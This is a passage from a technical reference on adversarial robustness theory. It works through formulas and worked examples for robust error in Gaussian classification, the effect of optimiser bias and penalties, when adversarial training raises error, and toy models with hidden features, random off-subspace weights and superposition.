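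Vilucchio and colleagues also compare l2 and l-infinity attacks on trained classifiers, after rescaling the budgets so that both attacks stay effective in any dimension. The l2 attack gave higher robust errors. This ordering follows from the rescaling alone, which matches the Euclidean lengths of the largest perturbations and so makes the l2 ball contain the l-infinity ball, although they take it as evidence that the geometry of an attack matters beyond its budget. By their formulas, when the weights are spread out like Gaussian noise, the l-infinity attack lowers margins about 80% as much as the l2 attack does (a factor of √(2/π)).

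### The best possible rule for Gaussian classes

How far a trained classifier falls short can be measured when the best possible robust error is known. For two equally likely Gaussian classes and an l2 budget ε below ‖μ‖₂, the rule from Kumano given earlier achieves it. The budget determines τ:

w = (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, where τ solves τ‖(Σ + τI)⁻¹μ‖₂ = ε.

No classifier of any kind, linear or not, has a lower robust error. The same w minimises half the variance of the margin, minus its mean, plus a ridge penalty τ‖w‖₂²/2, so the attack budget fixes the strength of the penalty. Substituting w into the Gaussian formula for the robust error simplifies it to

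lowest robust error = Φ( −√(wᵀΣw) ).

In the earlier example with μ = (1, 0.05), τ is 0.42 and √(wᵀΣw) is 0.70, which gives the same robust error of 24.1%.

If Σ is a multiple of the identity, the optimal direction is μ for every budget, so accuracy and robustness do not conflict. With ‖μ‖₂ = 2, noise of standard deviation 1 and a budget of 0.5, the best robust error is 6.7%. A classifier with the tilt of (0.8, 0.6) relative to μ has a robust error of 13.6%. More generally, the accurate and robust rules coincide whenever μ lies within a single eigenspace of Σ, that is, when the noise has the same variance in every direction that contributes to the signal. This is the single-block case, where adversarial training also makes no difference in the end.

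Kumano studies linear transformers, simplified attention models that infer a classifier from labelled examples in their input. When μ has components in directions of different variance, Kumano proves that standard training leaves a constant gap to the lowest robust error, even with unlimited training tasks and examples. Adversarial training closes this gap. In one of Kumano's settings, a single example is enough to get within a given distance of the lowest standard error, but getting equally close to the lowest robust error takes a number of examples that grows like √d.

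Taheri and colleagues measure the remaining gap at finite α, for Gaussian classes with equal noise in every direction and l-infinity attacks. Both errors fall steadily as α grows, and the robust error approaches the best possible one. The best training budget is usually larger than the test budget, and more so when data are scarce. The effect on the standard error changes with α:

- At very small α, the training budget makes no difference to the standard error.
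- At intermediate α, a little adversarial training lowers it.
- At large α, adversarial training raises it.

The optimal rule above assumes equally common classes. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) proves that with unequal classes no classifier minimises both the standard and the robust error. The bias term is one source of the conflict. With noise of standard deviation σ in every direction, a unit-length w along μ and a +1 class of probability p, the best bias for an l2 attack is

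b = σ² log(p / (1 − p)) / (2(‖μ‖₂ − ε)).

The attack brings the classes closer together, so the more robust classifier favours the more common class more strongly.

### Choosing the penalty on the weights

The optimal rule for an l2 attack uses an l2 penalty. For other attacks, the natural candidate for the penalty is the dual norm of the weight vector w, which determines how much the attack reduces the margin. An l2 penalty is the same for all weight vectors of equal Euclidean length, but an l-infinity attack reduces the margin more when the weight is spread over many coordinates. An l1 penalty accounts for this difference.

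*On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* supports this reasoning with an upper bound on the gap between robust error in training and in testing. The bound uses the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of classifiers can fit random labels. An attack adds a term to the bound on this complexity, equal to ε/(2√n) times the largest dual norm that the penalty allows. Penalising the dual norm therefore controls this term directly. The bound on the gap might be loose, as the paper acknowledges, so it explains why a penalty might work but doesn't predict the error.

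The same paper calculates exact errors in the high-dimensional limit, with the strength of each penalty optimally tuned. Against l-infinity attacks, the l1 penalty beats the l2 penalty when the budget is large and α is small. As α approaches zero, the boundary error vanishes under the l1 penalty but not under the l2 or l3 penalties. Part of this advantage has limited practical value, because with almost no data every classifier has a standard error near one half, and the l1 penalty only keeps the classifier from doing worse than guessing.

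The advantage shrinks when the budget is small or data are plentiful. According to the paper, the l2 penalty should be the better choice for Gaussian data when there is no attack. At α = 1, the best penalty has the form Σ|wᵢ|^r, and r moves smoothly from 2 to 1 as the budget grows, so neither the l1 nor the l2 penalty is optimal at intermediate budgets.

Tanner and colleagues found that, with uncorrelated features and an l2 attack, a well-tuned ridge penalty does not make adversarial training redundant, even though the adversarial loss already contains the dual norm. When they tuned the penalty to minimise the standard error separately for each training budget, that error still depended on the budget. For small budgets, they show that adversarial training is approximately standard training with two added penalties, one proportional to √(wᵀM_train w) and the other to its square. The strengths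 of these penalties depend on the data, including the margins of the training inputs that change sides under attack.

### The optimiser as a hidden penalty

Even without an explicit penalty, the training algorithm favours some solutions over others. Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, start from a known result in robust optimisation. If a hyperplane separates the training set and w is scaled so that the smallest margin is 1, an attack of size ε flips no training input as long as ε‖w‖_dual is below 1. The classifier that withstands the largest attack on the training set is therefore the one with the smallest dual norm.

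They combine this with a result on steepest descent. A steepest descent method takes the step that reduces the loss fastest relative to the step's length in some norm. On separable data with the exponential loss, such a method converges to the classifier with the largest margin relative to that norm. Each optimiser therefore gives the greatest possible robustness on the training set to one type of attack:

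| Optimiser | Norm of w that it keeps small | Attack it withstands best |
|---|---|---|
| Sign gradient descent, which changes every weight equally | l-infinity | l1 |
| Gradient descent | l2 | l2 |
| Coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time | l1 | l-infinity |

Max-margin training gives robustness to l2 attacks without adversarial examples or a choice of attack budget, but only on the training inputs. In the toy example with 50 samples in 1,000 dimensions, the max-margin classifier withstands larger l2 attacks on its training set than any other linear classifier, yet it still puts a weight of 0.6 on noise.

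*The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2024) finds that when the learner also trains adversarially, the algorithm effectively minimises a combination of two norms, its own and the attack's dual norm. With l-infinity attacks, gradient descent can therefore lead to a high robust error on new inputs, while coordinate descent can achieve a much lower one. The difference disappears at the largest training budget for which the data remain separable, because all the max-margin classifiers are then the same. *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* finds that the choice of penalty matters more as the budget grows. This is consistent with the first result, because an explicit penalty can still affect the solution once the training data are no longer separable.

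### When fitting the training set perfectly hurts

All of these optimisers, run to convergence on separable data, classify every training input correctly. Donhauser and colleagues show that stopping short of a perfect fit can lower the robust error, even when the labels contain no noise. The reason is easiest to see in linear regression, where the learner predicts the number w*·x and pays the squared error. For uncorrelated Gaussian inputs, the prediction error before an attack is Gaussian with variance

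R = ‖w* − w_∥‖₂² + ‖w_⊥‖₂².

A score-preserving l2 attack increases the absolute error by ε‖w_⊥‖₂, so the average squared error becomes

R + ε²‖w_⊥‖₂² + ε‖w_⊥‖₂ √(8R/π).

A ridge penalty shrinks both parts of w. Shrinking w_⊥ reduces the error, but shrinking w_∥ moves it further from w*. Without an attack, the two parts of the error count equally, and the best penalty is zero if the data are noiseless. An attack increases the error only through w_⊥, which favours a positive penalty. The best penalty grows with the number of dimensions per sample. Stopping gradient descent early has a similar effect to a ridge penalty.

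Donhauser and colleagues trained logistic regression classifiers against l-infinity perturbations with a budget of 0.1, using 1,000 samples in 8,000 dimensions. A ridge penalty and early stopping each gave lower standard and robust errors than the robust max-margin classifier, which is the limit of training without either. The max-margin classifier minimises the l2 norm of w although the attack is l-infinity, so this mismatch could explain some of its weakness. A mismatch can't explain the regression result, where the penalty and the attack both use the l2 norm. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) notes that these results concern particular solutions that fit the training data perfectly, and that other perfect fits might be more robust.

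## When training against signal-directed attacks raises robust error

Training against the attack expected at test time, as practitioners usually do, can increase robust error. Clarysse and colleagues prove this for a toy distribution when there are fewer samples than dimensions. In that setting, training against signal-directed attacks gives a higher robust error than standard training, and the error increases with the size of the perturbations allowed in training.

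Kumano proves that adversarial training can reduce standard accuracy even with unlimited data, but only when the most accurate rule differs from the most robust one. On the toy distribution both are e₁, which has zero standard error and zero robust error for any signal-directed attack smaller than r/2, so a conflict between accuracy and robustness is not what raises robust error here.

### How the attack tilts the classifier

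The proof requires n < d − 1, perturbations of the form βe₁ with |β| ≤ ε_train < r/2, and training until it reaches the robust max-margin classifier. The noise has standard deviation 1 throughout this section. A unit-length classifier has the form w = (a, bv), where a is the signal weight, v is a unit vector in the noise coordinates, and a² + b² = 1.

1. For any w with a > 0, the worst perturbation moves each training input by ε_train against its label along e₁. Its signal coordinate changes from y·r/2 to y(r/2 − ε_train), and its noise coordinates stay the same. Adversarial training is therefore standard max-margin training on classes that are only r − 2ε_train apart.
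2. The smallest training margin is a(r/2 − ε_train) plus b times the smallest margin that v achieves on the noise coordinates alone. The best v is the max-margin classifier for those coordinates. Let γ be its smallest margin. With n < d − 1, some v separates the noise perfectly, so γ is positive.
3. The learner maximises a(r/2 − ε_train) + bγ. This is the inner product of (a, b) with (r/2 − ε_train, γ), and it is largest when the two vectors are parallel. Hence w is proportional to [r − 2ε_train, 2γv].
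4. At test time the attack lowers the average margin to a(r/2 − ε_test), while the noise in the margin has standard deviation b. Substituting the ratio of a to b from step 3 gives

robust error = Φ( −(r/2 − ε_train)(r/2 − ε_test) / γ ).

The noise margin γ depends on the training set but not on ε_train. A larger training budget therefore raises the robust error at every test budget below r/2, including zero, where the formula gives the standard error. This is the first part of the theorem.

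The attack shrinks the signal in the training data, but the noise remains as useful as before for separating the classes in that data. The trained classifier therefore relies more on noise, which does not help classify new inputs.

In high dimensions, γ is about √(d/n) because the noise vectors of different inputs are nearly orthogonal and each has length about √d. Their sum, with each vector multiplied by its label, points in a direction along which every training input has a margin of about √(d/n). With probability at least 1 − δ, γ lies within 1 + √(2 log(2/δ)/n) of √((d − 1)/n). For d = 1,000 and n = 50, √((d − 1)/n) is 4.47, and γ lies between 3.1 and 5.9 with probability at least 95%.

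The second part of the theorem turns this range into a lower bound on the damage. Let γ_min and γ_max be its ends and s = r/2 − ε_test. Then, with the same probability, adversarial training raises the robust error by at least

Φ( s·r / (2γ_min) ) − Φ( s(r/2 − min{ε_train, ε̃}) / γ_min ), where ε̃ = r/2 − γ_max/(√2·s).

The printed proof omits a factor of 2 in the exponent of the normal density. With the factor restored, the argument supports a smaller cutoff, ε̃ = r/2 − γ_max/s. Substituting the range of γ directly into the exact formula is simpler and gives a tighter result.

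Clarysse and colleagues checked the theorem on five simulated training sets with d = 1,000, n = 50, r = 12 and a test budget of 4. The gap between adversarial and standard training grew as the training budget went from 1 to 5, and they report that the lower bound closely predicted the gap. They trained for up to 10 million epochs because logistic regression approaches the max-margin direction very slowly.

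### Two worked cases

The figures below were calculated for this reference from the formulas, with d = 1,000, n = 50 and γ = 4.47. The first case has r = 12 and a test budget of 4, and the second has r = 6 and a test budget of 2.5. In both cases, adversarial training uses the test budget.

| | r = 12, standard training | r = 12, trained at 4 | r = 6, standard training | r = 6, trained at 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
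| Signal weight ÷ noise weight | 1.34 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| Standard error | 0.0% | 0.4% | 2.2% | 36.9% |
| Boundary error | 0.4% | 18.2% | 34.7% | 10.9% |
| Susceptibility | 0.4% | 18.5% | 36.8% | 20.9% |
| Robust error | 0.4% | 18.5% | 36.9% | 47.8% |

Some figures appear twice because swapping the training and testing budgets in the formula does not change the error. For example, training with a budget of 4 and testing without an attack gives the same error as training without an attack and testing with a budget of 4.

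The first case is more striking because standard training leaves almost no error, and adversarial training multiplies it by about fifty. Over the 95% range of γ, the increase is between 10 and 23 percentage points. In the second case, the classifier misclassifies more than a third of attacked inputs even after standard training, and after adversarial training it does little better than chance.

### Does rising standard error explain the damage?

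Clarysse and colleagues explain the result with the inequality robust error ≤ standard error + susceptibility. In their account, adversarial training lowers the classifier's susceptibility but raises its standard error by a larger amount.

The second case fits this account, since susceptibility falls by 16 points and standard error rises by 35 points. The first case does not fit, because susceptibility rises too, from 0.4% to 18.5%. Standard error reaches only 0.4%, so nearly all the new errors are on inputs that the classifier gets right before the attack.

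Their own appendix shows why both patterns occur. For a given γ, the susceptibility formula there amounts to

susceptibility = Φ( −(r/2 − ε_train)(r/2 − ε_test)/γ ) − Φ( −(r/2 − ε_train)(r/2 + ε_test)/γ ).

The first term is the robust error. The second is the share of inputs that start out so far on the wrong side that the attack cannot flip them. As the training budget grows, both terms grow. At first the robust error grows faster and susceptibility rises with it. Later the classifier gets so many inputs badly wrong that susceptibility falls. Differentiating puts the turning point where

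(r/2 − ε_train)² = γ² log( (r + 2ε_test)/(r − 2ε_test) ) / (r·ε_test).

In the second case, susceptibility peaks at 40.7% at a training budget of about 1.2, then drops. Clarysse and colleagues plot the same settings in their appendix and describe a slight rise followed by a large fall, so the formula and the simulation agree.

In the first case, the turning point is a training budget of about 5.2. The paper's main plot of the decomposition covers budgets from 1 to 5, with d = 1,000, n = 50, a test budget of 4 and, by default, r = 12. Under the formula, susceptibility rises to 31.5% over that range, but the text beside the plot describes a decrease, which would suit a smaller separation. The appendix also says that the falling regime dominates when samples are few, but the two cases have the same n and d and differ only in the separation and the test budget. Which regime dominates depends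 on the size of the signal relative to γ, which the number of samples only partly determines.

Both cases have a simpler explanation. As in the 101-coordinate example, relying less on the signal weakens the attack but shrinks the average margin in the same proportion, while the noise does not shrink. The robust error therefore depends only on the ratio of signal weight to noise weight, and it rises whenever that ratio falls.

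Clarysse and colleagues add a lower bound for the linear setting in the ICLR 2023 version of the paper. The robust error is at least the standard error plus half the susceptibility. This holds because the average margin is positive, so at least half of the inputs that an attack can flip are classified correctly before the attack. In the second case, after adversarial training, the lower and upper bounds are 47.3% and 57.8%, and the true value of 47.8% is close to the lower bound.

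Tanner and colleagues found that robust error is mostly standard error when samples are few and mostly boundary error when they are many. The first case has only 0.05 samples per dimension, yet almost all of its robust error is boundary error. Its classes have a wide gap between them, whereas inputs in Tanner and colleagues' model can lie arbitrarily close to the true boundary.

### Very little data and plenty of data

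The increase in robust error is largest at an intermediate number of samples. The next table uses the settings of another simulation by Clarysse and colleagues, with d = 10,000, r = 12, a test budget of 4 and a training budget of 4.5. The error rates are again calculated from the formula, with γ set to √(d/n).

| Samples | Robust error, standard training | Robust error, adversarial training | Increase, in points |
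|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35.2% | 46.2% | 11.0 |
| 50 | 19.8% | 41.6% | 21.8 |
| 200 | 4.5% | 33.6% | 29.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.0% | 17.1% | 17.1 |

With 10 samples, standard training barely learns the signal, so adversarial training can raise robust error only slightly. The increase peaks at about 205 samples, or 49 dimensions per sample. With more samples, γ shrinks and noise becomes a poor way to separate the training set, even after the attack has weakened the signal. In the simulation, which used 50 to 10,000 samples, the gap also grew with d/n, then narrowed once standard training failed to learn the signal.

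The theorem applies only up to n = d − 1, but its argument extends to far more data. Cover's classical counting result implies that the noise coordinates almost never separate the classes once n is well above 2d. Putting any weight on them then lowers the smallest training margin, so the max-margin classifier is exactly e₁, with or without adversarial training. In this model, adversarial training can therefore at best match standard training. On photographs, it does better than standard training once there is enough data, which the linear theorem cannot explain.

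### Attacks in a norm ball

A corollary extends the theorem to l1 balls, where the attack is the same as the signal-directed one if the signal weight is the largest. Clarysse and colleagues argue by contradiction that it is the largest when r > 2γ. If a noise weight were the largest, the attack would leave the signal unchanged and lower the noise margin to some γ′ ≤ γ, so w would be proportional to [r, 2γ′v′] for some unit vector v′. Since r > 2γ ≥ 2γ′, the signal weight would then exceed the length of the noise part, and therefore every noise weight, which contradicts the assumption.

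The condition r > 2γ appears only in the appendix. The first case meets it (12 against 8.9) and the second does not. The argument also has a gap, because it does not exclude a tie between the signal weight and a noise weight. As ε_train approaches r/2, the signal weight in the formula approaches zero, so some noise weight must eventually exceed it. A safer condition is that the formula's signal weight, r − 2ε_train, is at least as large as the largest entry of 2γv. An l1 attack is always at least as strong as a signal-directed attack of the same size, and under this condition the two are equally strong against the formula's classifier. That classifier therefore also solves the l1 problem. For d = 1,000 and n = 50, this largest entry is typically about 1. The first case easily meets the safer condition, with a signal weight of 4. The second has a signal weight of exactly 1 and may or may not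 meet it.

This doesn't happen with an l2 ball. The l2 attack lowers every margin by ε_train times the length of w. Every candidate w has length 1, so the attack lowers each candidate's smallest margin by the same amount and doesn't change their ranking. In the first case, l2 training at any budget below the best training margin, about 7.5, gives the same classifier as standard training.

Training against an l-infinity attack has the opposite effect and lowers robust error. A budget of 0.1 per coordinate reduces the signal's contribution to the training margin from 6 to 5.9, and the best contribution of the noise from 4.47 to between 1.9 and 2.4 (bounds calculated for this reference). The noise contribution falls more because the noise direction spreads its weight over 999 coordinates. The ratio of signal weight to noise weight therefore rises from 1.34 to about 2.5 or more. Results on the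 photographs partly support this, since Clarysse and colleagues found that training against small l2 and l-infinity balls lowered robust error there even with few samples.

Training across the signal, using only score-preserving l2 perturbations, helps more directly because it lowers the noise margin from γ to γ − ε_train and leaves the signal intact. In the second case, such training with a budget of 2.5 gives a robust error of 22.3% against the signal-directed test attack, compared with 36.9% for standard training and 47.8% for training on the test attack. This agrees with a hypothesis in the 2023 version that, with few samples, one should avoid training on attacks that remove much class information, whatever the attack at test time. However, as in noiseless regression, this training gives the learner the signal direction in advance.

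### Other learners

Clarysse and colleagues conjecture that other methods that fit the training set perfectly have the same problem. One of their examples is AdaBoost, which converges to the classifier with the largest margin relative to the l1 norm. They expect the shifted data to lead AdaBoost to a wrong sparse solution, even though the l1 norm favours sparse weight vectors and sparsity should help when the signal occupies one coordinate.

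The toy distribution supports the conjecture only at extreme budgets. With a + b fixed instead of a² + b², the learner puts all its weight on whichever part gives the larger margin. For d = 1,000 and n = 50, noise gives a margin of at most about 0.5 per unit of l1 norm. In the first case, the classifier puts all its weight on the signal until the training budget reaches about 5.5. Soon after that, it switches entirely to noise, and its error jumps to 50%.

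Stopping early would not solve the problem for logistic regression. After brief training, the classifier points roughly along the average of the attacked inputs, each multiplied by its label. That average has a signal part of r/2 − ε_train and a noise part of length √((d − 1)/n), so the tilt is almost the same as at convergence.

Networks can also fail by fitting noise. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) analyses a network whose inputs consist of patches, some with signal and some with noise, and assumes that a small share of the training samples is unlearnable. Under adversarial training, the network then memorises the noise in at least one of those samples. Its robust training error goes to zero, but its robust test error stays at or above roughly one half. The theorem covers only adversarial training, so it doesn't show that standard training would have done better.

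### When only the standard error rises

Earlier work had found that label-preserving adversarial training can raise standard error. In *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019), adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 3.5% to 45.8% but lowered standard accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%, even though the adversarially trained model fitted its training set perfectly. The paper then constructs a problem with a convex loss in which standard accuracy also falls, although one predictor is both the most accurate and the most robust. Because the loss is convex, the optimiser cannot be at fault, which leaves the shortage of data as the explanation.

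*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) analyses the effect in linear regression, where the learner picks the shortest weight vector that fits the data. Adversarial training also requires that certain perturbations leave the prediction unchanged. The true weight vector meets this requirement, but the shortest vector that fits the data and meets it can have higher error than the one picked without it.

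A small example, constructed for this reference, shows how. The true weights are (1, 1, 0), and the training data fix the first weight at 1 but contain no information about the other two. Standard training gives (1, 0, 0). Let the second and third coordinates be Gaussian with variances 1 and 10, so that the average squared error is 1. The perturbation (−1, 1, 1) does not change the true score. If it must not change the learned score either, the last two weights must sum to 1, and the shortest solution is (1, ½, ½). This solution puts a weight of ½ on the high-variance third coordinate, whose true weight is 0, and the squared error rises to 2.75. If the adversary can add or subtract the perturbation, the worst-case squared error still falls, from 3.6 to 2.75. Adversarial training therefore improves robustness but reduces accuracy in this example, whereas it reduces both on the toy distribution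 of Clarysse and colleagues.

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* proposes robust self-training as the remedy. Among the weight vectors that fit the labels and give the same predictions under the perturbations, this method selects the one whose predictions on unlabelled inputs are closest to the standard classifier's. In the example, it gives the weights (1, 10/11, 1/11) and a squared error of 0.09, lower than with either earlier method.

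Clarysse and colleagues suspect that such remedies may not work against signal-directed attacks, because these attacks can alter every relevant feature, but they leave testing this to future work. The toy distribution gives some reason to think the remedies could work. In the first case, the standard classifier labels practically every new input correctly, so a learner could use it to label a large unlabelled set. With well over 2d such inputs, max-margin training recovers e₁ even under attack.

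### When more data hurts

Min, Chen and Karbasi, in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2021), report that additional training data can raise an adversarially trained classifier's test loss on unperturbed inputs. They use two Gaussian classes with means μ and −μ, l-infinity attacks, weights limited to the range from −W to W, and the linear loss −y w·x, which keeps falling as the margin grows. They prove that under a weak adversary, more data always lowers the test loss. Under a medium adversary, the loss falls, rises and falls again as data is added. Under a strong adversary, whose budget is at least as large as the class mean, the loss eventually rises with every added sample.

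In one dimension the strong regime has a simple cause. The learner uses the coordinate at full weight W if the training average of yx exceeds ε in size, and gives it zero weight otherwise. With noise of standard deviation σ, the expected test loss is therefore

−Wμ [ Φ( √n(μ − ε)/σ ) − Φ( −√n(μ + ε)/σ ) ].

For μ = 1, σ = 2, W = 1 and ε = 1.5, the loss is −0.32 with 2 samples, −0.21 with 10 and −0.006 with 100. A small sample sometimes overestimates the signal by enough that the learner keeps using it. As the sample grows, the estimate becomes accurate enough to show that the adversary can cancel the signal, and the learner correctly stops using it.

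For any budget below μ, however, the same expression keeps falling as n grows, so this direct calculation does not reproduce the theorem's medium regime. Experiments provide separate evidence for that regime. When Min and colleagues trained one-dimensional threshold classifiers using the number of errors as the loss, with μ = σ = 1, the test error went through a rising stage and then a falling one as the training set grew, for budgets between 0.7 and 1. With a linear SVM in two dimensions, more data raised the test loss at a budget of 0.7, below the class mean of 1 in each coordinate.

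Extra data has the opposite effect on the distribution that Clarysse and colleagues study. For any training budget below r/2, more samples reduce γ, which lowers both standard and robust error. When the budget preserves the true class, the problem is a shortage of data, whereas in the strong regime of Min and colleagues, the adversary can erase the class difference altogether.

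## Toy models with hidden features or several linear pieces

The linear results assume that the adversary changes the same values the classifier takes as input, and that one weight vector applies to every input. Some small models drop one of these assumptions and still have a formula for the attack direction. In most of them, the attack still exploits weight that is unnecessary for the task. That weight can come from random initial values or from representing more features than there are dimensions, and more data doesn't always remove it.

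### Labels that depend on hidden variables

In the latent-variable model of Vilucchio and colleagues, the label is the sign of w*·z, where z is a vector of d hidden variables. The classifier receives only the p features x = Fz + u, where F is a fixed matrix and u is independent noise, and learns a weight vector θ with p entries. The adversary changes z; if it changed x directly, the earlier linear analysis would carry over. In high dimensions, training a linear classifier on such features is equivalent to training a two-layer network of width p whose first layer is random and fixed.

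Moving z by δ changes the score by θ·Fδ = (Fᵀθ)·δ, so the effective weight vector is Fᵀθ. A score-preserving attack lowers the margin by ε times D, the dual-norm distance from Fᵀθ to the line through w*. If z and u are Gaussian with variances 1/d and 1/p per coordinate, the earlier formula for susceptibility becomes

2Φ( εD / S ) − 1, where S² = ‖Fᵀθ‖₂²/d + ‖θ‖₂²/p.

When p is larger than d, some nonzero weight vectors satisfy Fᵀθ = 0. Weight in those directions responds only to the noise u, so the adversary cannot use it. This weight increases S, the spread of the scores, but not D, so the adversary can push fewer inputs across the decision boundary.

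The drawback is a noisier score. The next table, calculated for this reference, uses the classifier at 36.9° to the signal, with an l2 budget of 0.5 and hidden variables rescaled to variance 1. In the second column, weight that the attack cannot reach doubles the variance of the score.

| Score-preserving l2 attack | No unreachable weight | With unreachable weight |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 20.5% | 30.9% |
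| Susceptibility | 23.6% | 16.8% |
| Boundary error | 13.6% | 8.9% |
| Robust error | 34.1% | 39.7% |

Unreachable weight is more useful when it lets the classifier fit quirks of the training set without distorting the weights on z. Vilucchio and colleagues connect this to benign overfitting, in which a model fits its training set perfectly and still predicts well.

They then tuned the training budget and ridge penalty for each setting and varied the number of features. Over the range they plot, the ordinary robust error and the score-preserving boundary error stayed about constant or rose slightly as p/n increased. The score-preserving robust error fell, and it fell faster with more data. Standard error is the difference between the two score-preserving errors, so it must have fallen too. Wider models therefore classified more inputs correctly, while the attack caused errors on about as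 many of those inputs or slightly more. The best number of features depended on the amount of data.

Vilucchio and colleagues saw the same trends when they replaced the linear classifier with a trained ReLU network of 256 hidden units and raised p from 1,000 to 16,000. On random features of MNIST digits and of clothing images, the score-preserving boundary error again rose with p, but whether the robust error rose or fell depended on the amount of data.

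For extreme overparameterisation, with p/n going to infinity at fixed n/d, they derive that both score-preserving trends reverse, so the score-preserving robust error rises and the boundary error falls. The result covers logistic loss with l2 training and l2 attacks, but not the ordinary robust error. By their formulas, the standard error also rises. The score-preserving robust error rises by a fraction e^(−ε²/2) of that amount, where ε is the rescaled budget, and the falling boundary error cancels the rest. At ε = 0.5, the fraction is 88%.

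This reversal needs checking because it depends on the classifier's alignment with w* vanishing as p grows. For p > d, their matrix F copies the hidden variables into the first d features and leaves only noise in the others. A simple test case is the classifier whose weight vector is the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. Logistic regression approaches this direction under a strong ridge penalty. As p grows, the cosine between the classifier's effective weights and w* tends to √(2α/(2α + π)), with α = n/d, and the noise features contribute almost nothing to new scores. At α = 2, its standard error tends to 23%, whereas vanishing alignment would imply 50%.

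In this model, score-preserving vulnerability comes from noise directions, which are hidden variables that influence the score but are irrelevant to the label.

### Random weights outside the data

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, find a different source of unneeded weight. Their network is

N(x) = Σ uᵢ max(wᵢ·x, 0),

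with m neurons. The first-layer weights start as Gaussian noise of variance 1/d and then train on the logistic loss, while the output weights uᵢ stay fixed at ±1/√m. All the data lie in a subspace of d − ℓ dimensions, which leaves ℓ directions in which no input ever varies.

Each gradient step adds a combination of training inputs to wᵢ, so it changes wᵢ only inside the subspace. The component outside the subspace keeps its random initial value, regardless of training time or sample size. A linear classifier with random starting weights would behave the same way. Tanay and Griffin's boundaries tilted towards directions of low variance because those directions helped fit the training data. Here the data have zero variance outside the subspace, and the tilt is left over from initialisation.

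At any input in the subspace, the part of the network's gradient that points out of the subspace has length at least

√( kℓ / (2md) )

with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16), where k is the number of active neurons. If half the neurons are active and half the dimensions lie outside the data, the bound is 0.35.

A large gradient doesn't guarantee a small successful attack, because neurons switch on and off as the input moves. Melamed and colleagues therefore construct a perturbation explicitly, by summing the off-subspace parts of the input weights of all neurons with negative output weights and subtracting those of all neurons with positive output weights. Moving a +1 input along this vector raises the pre-activations of the neurons with negative output weights and lowers those of the neurons with positive output weights. Moving in the opposite direction works for −1 inputs. As with a linear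 classifier, the same direction works for every input, and only the sign and length change.

The length needed is at most 8√2·|N(x)|·(m/k′)·√(d/ℓ), where m is the number of neurons, k′ is the number of active neurons whose output weight opposes the prediction, and ℓ is the number of dimensions outside the data. If the output, m/k′ and d/ℓ stay fixed, this bound doesn't grow with d, whereas the length of an input with coordinates of order 1 grows as √d. But the constants are loose, and the theorem requires ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1)log(m²d). For ten neurons in 10,000 dimensions, that means ℓ must be about 4,000 or more. With ℓ at 4,000, an output of 1 and two opposing active neurons, the bound is 89, not much less than the input's length of 100.

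Smaller initial weights or an l2 penalty make the network more robust in these directions. The penalty shrinks the off-subspace weights at every step, and the data produce no gradient to counteract it. Real images lie only approximately in a subspace. In MNIST, 153 of 784 principal components account for 95% of the variance, and in CIFAR-10, 216 of 3,072 do, but a network can still learn from the variance in the remaining directions.

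### Averaged class means

Attacks can also stay within the data's subspace and follow the difference between class means. In an example constructed for this reference, the data form k tight clusters with orthogonal centres of length R, with half the clusters labelled +1 and half −1. One network has two neurons. The first neuron's weight vector is the sum of the +1 centres, and its output weight is positive. The second neuron's weight vector is the sum of the −1 centres, and its output weight is negative.

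This network classifies every centre correctly. Its output at a +1 centre is R², and its gradient along the line from the average +1 centre to the average −1 centre has length √k·R, so a push of length R/√k brings the score to zero. The push uses the signal, but it blends all the clusters of a class, so most of it changes the input's similarity to clusters the input does not belong to. A network with one neuron per cluster, each with a bias that keeps it off until the input's inner product with that centre exceeds R²/2, still classifies every centre correctly after any push shorter than R/2. With 100 clusters, averaging cuts the safe distance from at least R/2 to R/10.

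The example doesn't show that training leads to such a network. A 2022 theorem by Vardi and colleagues, which Melamed and colleagues contrast with their own, does concern training. It shows that if gradient descent with infinitely small steps might converge to a two-layer ReLU network, and the training points are nearly orthogonal, then that network has a small successful perturbation at each training point. The theorem requires a limited number of samples and covers only training points, whereas the subspace result applies to any input in the subspace.

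### Features that share dimensions

A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them non-orthogonal directions, an arrangement called superposition. This works when few features are active at once, because activating one feature then only slightly disturbs the readings of the others. The size of this disturbance, called interference, depends on the inner product of the two feature directions.

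Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested the idea on a task with a known ground truth. Each input holds several numbers between 0 and 1 for each class, most of them zero, and the true class is the one with the largest total. A linear network compresses the input into fewer dimensions than there are classes, h = W_e x, and computes the class scores from h. To move the prediction from class a to class b, the best l2 perturbation is proportional to

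W_eᵀ(w_b − w_a),

where w_a and w_b are the weights that read the two scores from h. This is the several-class linear attack again. It changes the evidence for every class whose direction is not orthogonal to w_b − w_a, including classes that have nothing to do with the choice between a and b.

For example, suppose a network represents four classes in two dimensions, with classes 1 and 3 pointing in opposite directions along one axis and classes 2 and 4 along the other. The input (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0.1), which lists the evidence for each class, becomes h = (0.6, 0.3), and the network correctly picks class 1. The best attack towards class 2 lowers the evidence for classes 1 and 4 and raises it for classes 2 and 3, all by the same amount. Changing each by 0.08 gives the input (0.52, 0.48, 0.08, 0.02) and h = (0.44, 0.46). The network now picks class 2, although class 1 still has the most evidence.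 In the comparison between classes 1 and 2, the learned weights are tilted by 45° from the true rule. More training data cannot completely remove this kind of tilt, because four orthogonal directions do not fit into two dimensions.

Stevinson and colleagues counted only label-preserving attacks as successful. They compared PGD's perturbations with the formula, using five networks of each size and a budget of 0.2.

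| Classes | Hidden dimensions | Cosine between PGD and formula |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 0.97 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.96 |
| 90 | 30 | 0.92 |

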